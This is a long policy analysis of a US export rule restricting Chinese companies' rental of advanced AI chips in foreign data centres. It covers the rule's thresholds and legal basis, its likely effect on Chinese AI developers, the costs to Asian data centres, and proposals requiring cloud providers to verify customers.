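| H100s at the site | H100s that Chinese companies use | TPP of those chips | Over 12 million TPP? | Does one Chinese company use over 50%? |
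|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One company, 400 | 6.3 million | No | Yes, 80% |
| 20,000 | One company, 2,000 | 31.7 million | Yes | No, 10% |
| 5,000 | Two companies, 2,000 each | 63.3 million | Yes | No, 40% each |
| 2,000 | One company, 1,500 | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes, 75% |

The third row assumes that the two companies are unrelated and that BIS applies the 50% test to each separately. The test's reference to "the" primary user suggests that BIS would do so.

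An operator can escape the relative test by finding other customers or expanding the site. If the data centre in the first row grew to 1,000 chips and rented the new ones to Malaysian firms, the Chinese company's share would fall to 40% even though it still rented the same number of chips. Such changes don't affect the absolute test. A cloud provider could therefore follow Nvidia's instruction to sell at least 51% of its capacity to non-Chinese companies and still exceed the legal threshold. For example, a provider with 20,000 H100s at one site could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies under that instruction, but it would be about 13 times over the threshold.

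The relative test covers small sites that the absolute test misses, but it matters mainly for past conduct. Section 744.24 applies only from November 2026, whereas BIS believes its reading of section 744.23 has been correct since 2023. BIS advises companies that broke the older control to report their own violations through a "voluntary self-disclosure". If BIS's reading is right, suppliers may have needed licences for the chips in some well-known rentals. These could include INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia and Tencent's near Osaka, if the customer used more than half of the data centre's compute.

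### Reserved capacity or metered use?

Both tests depend on how BIS measures a customer's share of a data centre. TPP does not include time, and "access" normally means what someone can use, which suggests that section 744.24 counts capacity rather than use. A Chinese company that reserves 1,000 H100s and leaves them idle still has access to 15.8 million TPP, and an hour's access to 758 chips counts as much as a year's.

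This approach is harder to apply to on-demand customers. Suppose Chinese customers of a cloud with 10,000 H100s use 500 of them on average and 1,200 at peak. That is 7.9 million TPP on average and 19 million at peak. If their contracts let them request any available machine, they arguably have access to all 158 million. An operator that wanted certainty could cap their combined use at 757 chips.

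The 50% test refers to a "remote end user", which seems to mean actual use rather than reserved capacity, and the two measures can give opposite results. At a site with 10,000 identical chips, a Chinese tenant might reserve 4,000 and run them constantly, while other tenants reserve the remaining 6,000 but use only half of them on average. The Chinese tenant would have 40% of the reserved capacity but 57% of the metered use (4,000 ÷ 7,000). Its share of use could also cross 50% because another customer used fewer chips that month, which the supplier could hardly have known when it shipped them. Reserved capacity would be a fairer basis for an export rule, since the supplier can ask to see the contracts in advance.

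### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS presents the rule as a modest step. In its announcement, it said it aimed to align controls on remote access with the existing controls on shipments, so that companies could not get around them by using data centres in third countries. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which quotes the phrase from TechCrunch. Formally, BIS still licenses the movement of chips and has only added a question about who will use them.

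WilmerHale doubts that this is all BIS is doing. In its view, the agency appears to be regulating a service, often one that a foreign company provides to another foreign company, even though BIS had advised since 2009 that such services were outside the EAR. The firm also points to BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that BIS would not have needed the bill if the existing statute already gave it this power. That argument has some force, but agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they think they have, to avoid lawsuits. The law firm Wiley takes a middle position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It thinks BIS has narrowed its old advice considerably but has not abandoned it.

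BIS's legal authority is probably stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. It has a strong case for asking who will use a chip before allowing its export. In a 2009 opinion, BIS accepted that conditions on remote use can still apply when a computer becomes part of a cloud, and its January 2026 rule required licence applicants to list remote users. Its case is weaker when it treats a new rental contract as a "transfer" of hardware that stays in the same rack under the same operator. Its claim over existing rentals is weaker still, because no chip moves and nothing about its use changes. A court could therefore uphold the licence requirement for new shipments and reject the 90-day deadline.

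### Did the 2023 control always cover rentals?

The best argument for BIS's reading is that the 2023 rule referred to chips "for" a Chinese company, not only to chips going "to" one. If a Malaysian firm buys a cluster because Alibaba has agreed to rent all of it for five years, it is natural to describe the chips as "for" Alibaba.

The history suggests otherwise. When BIS wrote the control, it was asking the public how to deal with IaaS, and companies could still rely on its 2009 and 2014 advice. The May 2026 guidance was a good opportunity to mention the 50% test, but it discussed only the location and parentage of the companies receiving chips. Wiley and A&O Shearman both say remote access was open to Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review ridicules the idea that the prohibition had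 existed all along without anyone noticing.

None of this is quite conclusive. BIS's question in 2023 was about IaaS customers in general, including those who rent a small part of a large cloud, so the agency could have asked it while believing that a data centre built for one Chinese tenant was already covered. But BIS did not publish a figure of 50% until November 2026, and a supplier could not have derived it from the words "for an entity". It would be hard to justify penalising a supplier for a 2024 shipment to a data centre where a Chinese tenant used 55% of the compute. A penalty would be easier to justify if the supplier had known that the site was being built for a single Chinese company.

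### Why data centres in the United States are outside the text

Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's delivery of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The note on customer checks refers to the "foreign data center", and BIS's introduction to the rule refers to data centres outside the United States. The National Law Review therefore concludes that the rule does not reach compute rented from an American site.

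Whether the rule applies depends on the location of the chips, not the nationality of the operator. It has no exception for American operators, so it applies if Oracle rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to Tencent. It would not apply to the same rental in Texas.

The rule covers clusters abroad but not those in the United States, which is strange for a rule about remote access, since an engineer in Shenzhen can train the same model on either. The gap exists because BIS acted without a new statute. BIS can regulate a foreign rental through its authority over the chip's export, but a chip that stays in the United States is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would avoid the problem by letting BIS control remote access itself. Until Congress passes it or the government finds another power to use, a Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor can look for a replacement in Virginia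 without falling under section 744.24.

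## What does closing the rental route achieve, and at what cost?

The remote-access rule could slow Chinese AI developers by several months. Nobody can measure its full effect yet, because data centres that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. American politicians, companies and analysts disagree about whether to close the rental route. The main alternative is to let Chinese companies keep renting under supervision.

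### The case for closing it

A ban on selling chips achieves little if the same customer can rent them. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has given similar warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as the easiest option for companies that cannot import the chips.

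Rented chips are also in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips, which makes them more useful for frontier training. For this reason, ChinaTalk estimates that rentals provide a fifth of all China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

Tan also argues that the rental route weakens Washington's bargaining position. Washington has used export licences to secure Chinese rare earths, but Chinese companies have less reason to want licensed chips if they can rent better ones abroad.

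Some supporters of strict controls think AI may be able to build its own successors without human help within months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes this view to many "tech hawks" and to Anthropic, which competes with the companies that the rule restricts. On this view, the United States should use its lead in compute while it can, and can slow its own developers for safety without falling behind only if Chinese developers slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues instead that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own and probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

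### The case for supervised access

A supplier can cut off a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre outside China, but the US government can't cut off access to a chip in Shanghai. Tan notes that US surveillance law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Intelligence agencies might learn what Chinese developers can do, although Tan considers the value of this an open question. The US government can also cut off access only once, so doing it early gives up a threat that might be more useful later.

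These advantages depend on who runs the data centre. American surveillance law gives the US government much less access to a Malaysian operator's records than to Oracle's. Supervised access would therefore work best if Chinese customers had to rent from American cloud companies, the arrangement Rhodium Group examines.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that China should stay reliant on American technology, and that tighter controls would speed up its efforts to replace it. Nvidia also earns money from the sales. The company has introduced some supervision of its own, telling cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese customers and requiring those that want to remain official partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

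Critics of Huang's argument doubt that Beijing would accept dependence on any terms. In Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says China intends to "either steal the technology or build the technology, or both". The Institute for Security and Technology finds that allowing H200 sales to China does not seem to have changed the country's push for domestic chips.

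China could also retaliate. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. The two governments later agreed to a one-year truce. China's foreign ministry has called the remote-access rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect China's interests. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

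Host governments have reason to prefer supervision, since their data centres earn money from Chinese tenants. In November Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures would help locate chips but would not identify tenants. The US rule also pressures host governments by threatening import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

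### What the two policies might do by 2030

Rhodium Group estimates what the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies would be under different scenarios. In its "transactional" scenario, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the United States restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for H200s.

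| Policy | US advantage in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These estimates allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If strict enforcement were the only reason China's chip production grew quickly instead of slowly, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as with permissive rentals and slow growth. So the push towards self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030, but would not make enforcement counterproductive until later, if at all. The rental rule accounts for only part of the difference between the scenarios.

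Rhodium Group considers it necessary to close unregulated remote access under either policy. The November rule leaves the choice open because BIS will consider licences case by case. The agency could approve rentals from American cloud companies and refuse the rest, which would amount to supervised access.

### How much delay does the rule cause?

ChinaTalk's model, published in November 2026, estimates how much later Chinese companies will reach a given level of compute because of the rule. Its headline estimate is six months. The model counts chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000, including clusters rented abroad.

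By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay. At that rate, the rule would have to stop between 50% and 60% of rented compute to cause a six-month delay.

Uncertainty about the share of rented compute the rule stops explains about half the spread in the model's results. That share depends on how much the rule covers, how much BIS licenses, and how much still reaches Chinese companies through disguised customers. Suppose the rule covers 95%, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the rest still reaches Chinese companies. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57%, which causes a delay of about six months. If BIS licenses half instead of a fifth, the rule stops 36% and the delay falls to about four months.

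ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all publicly known rented frontier compute, so the main unknowns are licensing and leakage. BIS expects only about a hundred extra applications a year and has not said how it will judge them. Since most of the known capacity is at three sites in Johor, a few approvals could considerably change the rule's effect.

A generous reading of the exception for recommender systems could do the same, because ByteDance is probably the largest tenant in Johor. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned that the exception could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

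The evidence is mixed on how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. ChinaTalk became more doubtful after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. But on 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, a step it had put off for months.

### Why less compute does not mean equally delayed models

A six-month delay in compute may put Chinese models less than six months further behind, because Chinese developers can copy methods that American laboratories have already tested, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, or steal a model's weights. They can also distil stronger models by training on their outputs.

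The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting rentals. The past relationship between compute and capability suggests that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. Epoch AI finds an average lead of about seven months in public releases. The Institute estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months, though the evidence for this is scarce.

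These figures also give a rough estimate of how the rule could affect capability. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so every doubling of the American compute advantage should add about the same amount of time to the lead. The current advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so each adds a little over three months. If Chinese developers lost all their rented compute, a third of what they can use for frontier training, the American advantage would rise from 16 to 24 times, adding about two months to the lead.

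This calculation probably understates the harm to a developer that rents most of its compute. It also leaves out the growth in rentals that the rule may prevent. And a developer that distils or steals a good model still needs chips to serve it to customers.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

The clearest public statement comes from Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training timelines of the company's next models, according to CNA. This is better evidence than an anonymous report, but it is a forecast, and Lau did not say how long the delay would be.

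Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, planned to release its flagship model GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites Reuters and attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But in the Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation. That person thought the new rule could delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model of about 3 trillion parameters was not ready that month.

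Moonshot has more to lose because it prefers to rent overseas. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that the usual six-month gap between releases could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all overseas compute, and that K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

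Safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot too, and it has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Lin reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two measures to affect different stages of development. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, in which developers refine an existing model, so the safeguards should delay updates first. Rented compute matters more for pretraining, the long initial run that produces a new flagship model.

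Chinese developers were already short of compute before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing K3 in July, and engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say shortages have repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. People may therefore blame the rule for some delays that would have happened anyway.

### Costs for data centres and their lenders

Some Asian data centres already have spare capacity. Ronit Jain, who runs the compute exchange Liquid Compute, says that providers in the region are seeking American customers because they no longer expect to rent to Chinese ones. The hourly price of a B300 on the company's index fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. This is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the price had also fallen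 during October. The November price was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier, so providers may find other customers fairly easily.

The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. The overall figure would rise to 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. An S&P Global Ratings analyst calculates that the rule's threshold corresponds to only about one megawatt, so the rule covers most data centres, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*.

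Losing a tenant is more serious for a provider with debt. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and Southeast Asian banks are the largest known lenders. Natixis cites a model in which a B200 cluster built mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. A provider that rents half its chips to one Chinese company would fall well below 80% if that company left and nobody replaced it.

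SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed deals may still go ahead, so this is an upper limit on the known losses so far.

Nvidia may lose sales to Chinese chipmakers, as Huang predicted. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, but it may give domestic suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting those chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has decided how much of its budget to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

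### Can Chinese companies replace the rented chips?

Huawei plans to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT is rated at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the speed of an H100. If the 2026 chips were that fast, a year's output would equal about 380,000 H100s. Chinese companies rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents for frontier work, and replacing them would take more than three years of production at that rate, even if none of the chips went to the other customers who already want them.

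More money from Tencent will not quickly produce more chips. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, faces limits on expansion, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, according to Mint's *China's AI race*. The November rule also tightened controls on such orders. ChinaTalk's model does not include this effect.

It is also uncertain how well Huawei's chips perform in long training runs. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on them. A successful run would show that the chips can train a frontier model but would not solve the shortage.

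The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily within US borders. If they now rent in the United States instead, the rule will have unintentionally produced something close to supervised access, but without requiring anyone to supervise it. Chinese companies would also compete with American ones for capacity, and people in the industry expect clusters big enough for new flagship models to be hard to find. Renting in the United States may not remain an option. ChinaTalk expects the government to address it, and lawmakers want to add export controls to the annual defence bill, according to Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*.

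The rental rule makes chips in China more valuable, which increases the reward for smuggling, though its licence requirements for five countries should make some smuggling routes harder. Chinese companies have built several large clusters at home with smuggled chips, including Blackwells, but industry insiders say these fall far short of demand. SemiAnalysis reportedly estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. If they deliver as much compute per watt as Anthropic's 2025 fleet, that is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, twice Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025.

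**Smaller leases.** A data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. Replacing 1.2 million H100-equivalents this way would take almost 1,600 unconnected sites. Small leases are more practical for serving users than for training, because many separate clusters can each run a copy of a finished model. Moving that work to small leases could free larger clusters in China for training.

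Customers who hide their identity seem to threaten the rule more than any of these legal substitutes do. Chinese companies are already exploring rentals in Europe through local entities with no obvious links to China, according to Hindustan Times. Such a deal could give a company access to a large cluster, but the supplier could end that access if the customer's identity became known.

### What would show within a year whether the rule works?

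The most direct evidence would be BIS's licensing decisions after 17 February 2027, especially how much TPP it approves and for whom. If it refuses most applications, satellite images and company accounts should show whether the Johor sites lose their Chinese tenants, find other tenants or carry on as before. Falling revenue from DayOne's largest customer would be better evidence than falling rental prices, which also depend on demand elsewhere.

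Comparing release dates among developers with different exposure to the rule could also help. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt to its hardware. If the rule is working, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind the other two in releasing newly pretrained models. If all four slow down equally, a general chip shortage or safeguards against distillation would be a more likely cause. This test can't be precise with only four companies, and a secret rental could invalidate it.

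If Moonshot released Kimi K4 in January 2027, it could have done most of the training before the deadline, so the release would not show that the rule had failed. A similarly ambitious successor six months later would be harder to explain that way, and analysts would need to know where Moonshot trained it. Training in Virginia or on Huawei chips would point to a legal substitute, while training in Johor without a licence would point to poor enforcement.

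The benchmark gap between American and Chinese models is a worse measure. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, but both models came out before the rule, and Artificial Analysis recently changed the index's method. The gap could widen next year because American laboratories speed up, even if Chinese developers keep every chip they rent.

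## What must cloud providers find out and report about their customers?

The remote-access rule can stop a Chinese company from renting a large cluster in Malaysia only if someone finds out that the customer is Chinese. The data centre is best placed to do this because it signs the contract and takes the payments. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a supplier to find out who its customer is, who owns that customer and, in some versions, what the service is for.

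American cloud companies have no general, binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they learn with the government, as CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in June (CNAS 2026). They probably collect some information anyway, especially about large customers.

### The parts of a KYC rule

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check any customer who uses enough compute to train a frontier model. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would take business from American companies and push China towards its own chips. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* points out that a chip seller has no oversight after the first sale, whereas a cloud company can keep verifying who its users are.

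| Part of the rule | What lawmakers must decide | Egan and Heim's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | All cloud companies, or only some | Those with enough chips to take a customer over the threshold |
| Customers | Foreign ones, or everyone | Everyone over the threshold |
| Starting size | Number of chips, speed or total FLOP | The total FLOP behind leading models of the day |
| Identity and ownership | How far up the chain of owners to look | Directors, senior managers and all beneficial owners |
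| Intended use | Whether to ask, and whether to check | A general description, and details of any sublease |
| Records and reports | What to keep, and what to send to the government | Keep records on everyone over the threshold; report high-risk customers |
| Refusal | Who can end the service, and when | The provider, if a customer crosses the threshold unchecked; the government, after a violation |

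The definition of a provider matters because customers can train models without renting whole machines. On a managed platform, the customer supplies the data and settings while the cloud company runs the machines. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Washington think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises the Senate version of that bill for covering only IaaS. The institute wants to add platform services, since a company that could not rent chips might train on a platform instead. A KYC rule that covered only IaaS would have the same gap.

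Egan and Heim would start the checks at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Usage adds up over a contract, so a provider may not know at first whether a customer will reach that threshold. Egan and Heim therefore suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of it. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a customer running 5,000 H100s in 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation would set off those warnings after about 29 and 47 days and reach the threshold after 59. But if a developer split its run among three clouds, as in the earlier example, each provider would count only 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and none would get even the first warning.

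Egan and Heim expect few borderline customers, because most use very little compute and a few use enormous amounts. An order for thousands of chips tends to go through a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. A threshold based on the number of chips would be simpler still, because the provider knows that number when it signs the contract.

To find out who is behind a company, banks look for its "beneficial owners". Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition, which covers any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. This definition is a poor fit for export controls, which depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. No individual owns 25% of Tencent, so a provider that asked a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore only for its large individual shareholders might truthfully be told there are none, although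 the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. A provider therefore has to ask about parent companies as well as people.

A provider can ask what a customer plans to do, but the answer is hard to check because training a model and running one can both keep thousands of chips busy. Egan and Heim suggest comparing the stated purpose with what the provider already knows, such as the type of cluster, how its chips are connected and the hours of use.

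Providers would report to the government only those customers who match a high-risk profile. Possible signs include presence on a sanctions list, an unclear source of funds, large data transfers to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. Another is a director's affiliation with a research institution in such a country. That sign would also flag many harmless companies, so a report should lead to questions rather than automatic refusal.

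### What the idea borrows from banking

American banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Egan and Heim's scheme copies most of these duties for cloud providers.

Their history of the banking rules suggests that such duties achieve little without penalties. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Some split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made this "structuring" a crime. A similar offence for compute would have to apply to developers, since only they are sure to know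 that they are splitting a training run.

A bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, which may be enough to raise suspicion. A cloud company has little more than usage data, and suspicious usage is harder to define. Money laundering is a crime, while training a large model is usually legal, so the government has to specify which customers or uses concern it.

Late reports are also less useful for compute than for money laundering. Investigators can sometimes freeze laundered money, but cutting off a customer's access to chips does not take away a trained model it has already downloaded.

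Banking rules also have strong international support. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards. A separate group lets 166 national financial intelligence units share information. Egan and Heim proposed an intergovernmental body for compute because customers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

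### From checking customers to enforcing rules

Heim and colleagues proposed a broader set of roles for cloud providers in 2024. As securers, providers would protect the models and data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they would hold information about customers and their compute use that officials may need. As verifiers, they would check who a customer is, what kind of work it is doing and how much compute it has used. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

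A provider may have little reason to enforce rules against an important customer. A company like DayOne could ruin itself by reporting its largest customer. The penalty for failing to report would have to outweigh that risk, or someone else would have to do the checking.

Later proposals combine KYC with other measures. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) adds restrictions on foreign ownership and measures to help customers switch providers, and includes sample legislation. In October 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called for new restrictions on access and stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent advanced chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. A month later, the remote-access rule introduced many of these measures, but only for data centres abroad.

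### What became of the official attempts

| Measure | Who would have had the duty | Starting size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, January 2021 | American IaaS providers | None for identity checks | Led to the proposed rule of January 2024 |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Cloud providers, developers and cluster owners | 10²⁶ operations for a model; 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
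| Proposed IaaS rule, January 2024 | American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks; large AI models for training reports | Not finalised |
| Proposed reporting rule, September 2024 | American developers and cluster owners | Over 10²⁶ operations, or over 10²⁰ operations per second | Not finalised |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Operators of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | A customer using enough compute to train a model that the bill covered | The governor vetoed it |

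In 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal carried out parts of both orders.

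Under the proposal, providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. They would also have logged the IP addresses from which customers managed their accounts and, as the National Law Review notes, the date and time of each access. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* used the same 25% test that banks use to identify beneficial owners. Accounts belonging to Americans were generally exempt, according to JD Supra, unless a foreign beneficial owner joined the account. But a provider would have had to learn something about every customer to know which were foreign. The proposal set no minimum size, so the checks would have covered even a foreign student who rented one server for an afternoon.

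Each provider would also have sent the Commerce Department an annual certificate describing its checks. According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the certificate would have included the number of customers, the number and locations of foreign beneficial owners, and the names of all foreign resellers. This would have given officials an overview of the market without a file on every customer. The American provider would also have had to collect the information from its foreign resellers, according to Arnold & Porter (2024), so the rule would have reached some intermediaries.

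Cloud providers would also have had to report separately any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" that could be used in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn notes that a provider could not have avoided this duty through wilful blindness. This was the closest the federal government came to requiring cloud companies to report rented training runs.

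*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that both parties have supported the idea, but the Commerce Department has not finalised the rule. Trump left his own 2021 order in place when he revoked Biden's, so the department may still have the authority to require identity checks. It would probably need a new legal basis to require reports on training.

BIS's September 2024 proposal covered developers and cluster owners rather than customers. Companies would have reported quarterly any plans to train a large model or acquire a large cluster in the next six months. The speed threshold for a large cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, 133 times the remote-access rule's threshold. A cloud company would have reported its cluster and a tenant its training run, but the proposal had no field linking the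 two reports.

SB 1047 would have placed more specific duties on companies that lease out computing clusters. They would have had to identify each customer, record how it paid, and assess whether it intended to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. They would also have had to keep their records for seven years, give them to California's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down everything the customer was training or running. These duties would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones.

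The bill did not require operators to ask who owned a customer, so Alibaba's Singaporean shell company could have given its own name, a working telephone number and a valid bank account. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. SB 53, which he signed a year later, places no duties on cluster operators.

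### The duties now in use

American officials have introduced customer checks mainly through export licences and enforcement guidance. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says that the Trump administration has applied many of the AI Diffusion Rule's know-your-customer requirements case by case. For example, the administration promised that licences for certain Middle Eastern countries would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

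**H200 exports.** In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell to China chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions include customer screening, lists of remote users, KYC and security procedures, and independent testing of the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The exporter must also show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers.

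These conditions depend on a Chinese company to check its own customers for the US government. American officials cannot easily inspect its records in China, and other Chinese companies may pressure it to let them use the chips. BIS's strongest sanction is to refuse the next licence, which matters only if the company wants more American chips.

**The remote-access rule.** In May 2025 BIS told exporters to be suspicious of an IaaS provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. The November 2026 rule made that advice close to a duty. Exporters must now ask how a data centre checks its customers and, according to the National Law Review, keep records of the answers.

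Existing data centres may struggle to answer these questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that their current contracts may not entitle them to the necessary information about their customers' customers. The rule also leaves most of the information with private companies, because the tenant answers the data centre and the data centre answers the exporter. BIS gets no regular list of tenants and what they rent, and it may not see the answers unless it investigates or receives a licence application.

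CNBC's sources say Nvidia does not currently sell chips to clients that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*. This is a stronger version of the 51% instruction that the Financial Times reported earlier in November. Nvidia gave that instruction orally, through its sales and regional teams, and only for new deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reports that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

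The policy's details are uncertain because it is unwritten. CNBC's version counts chips, while the Financial Times' version counts "services", which could mean revenue. If a provider rented 47% of its chips to a Chinese tenant at a price 30% above what others paid, it would get 54% of its revenue from that tenant. Nvidia's partners may also disagree about whether a Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese. But Nvidia can refuse to sell to a provider without proving that the provider broke a law, so providers that want more chips have a strong reason to answer Nvidia's questions.

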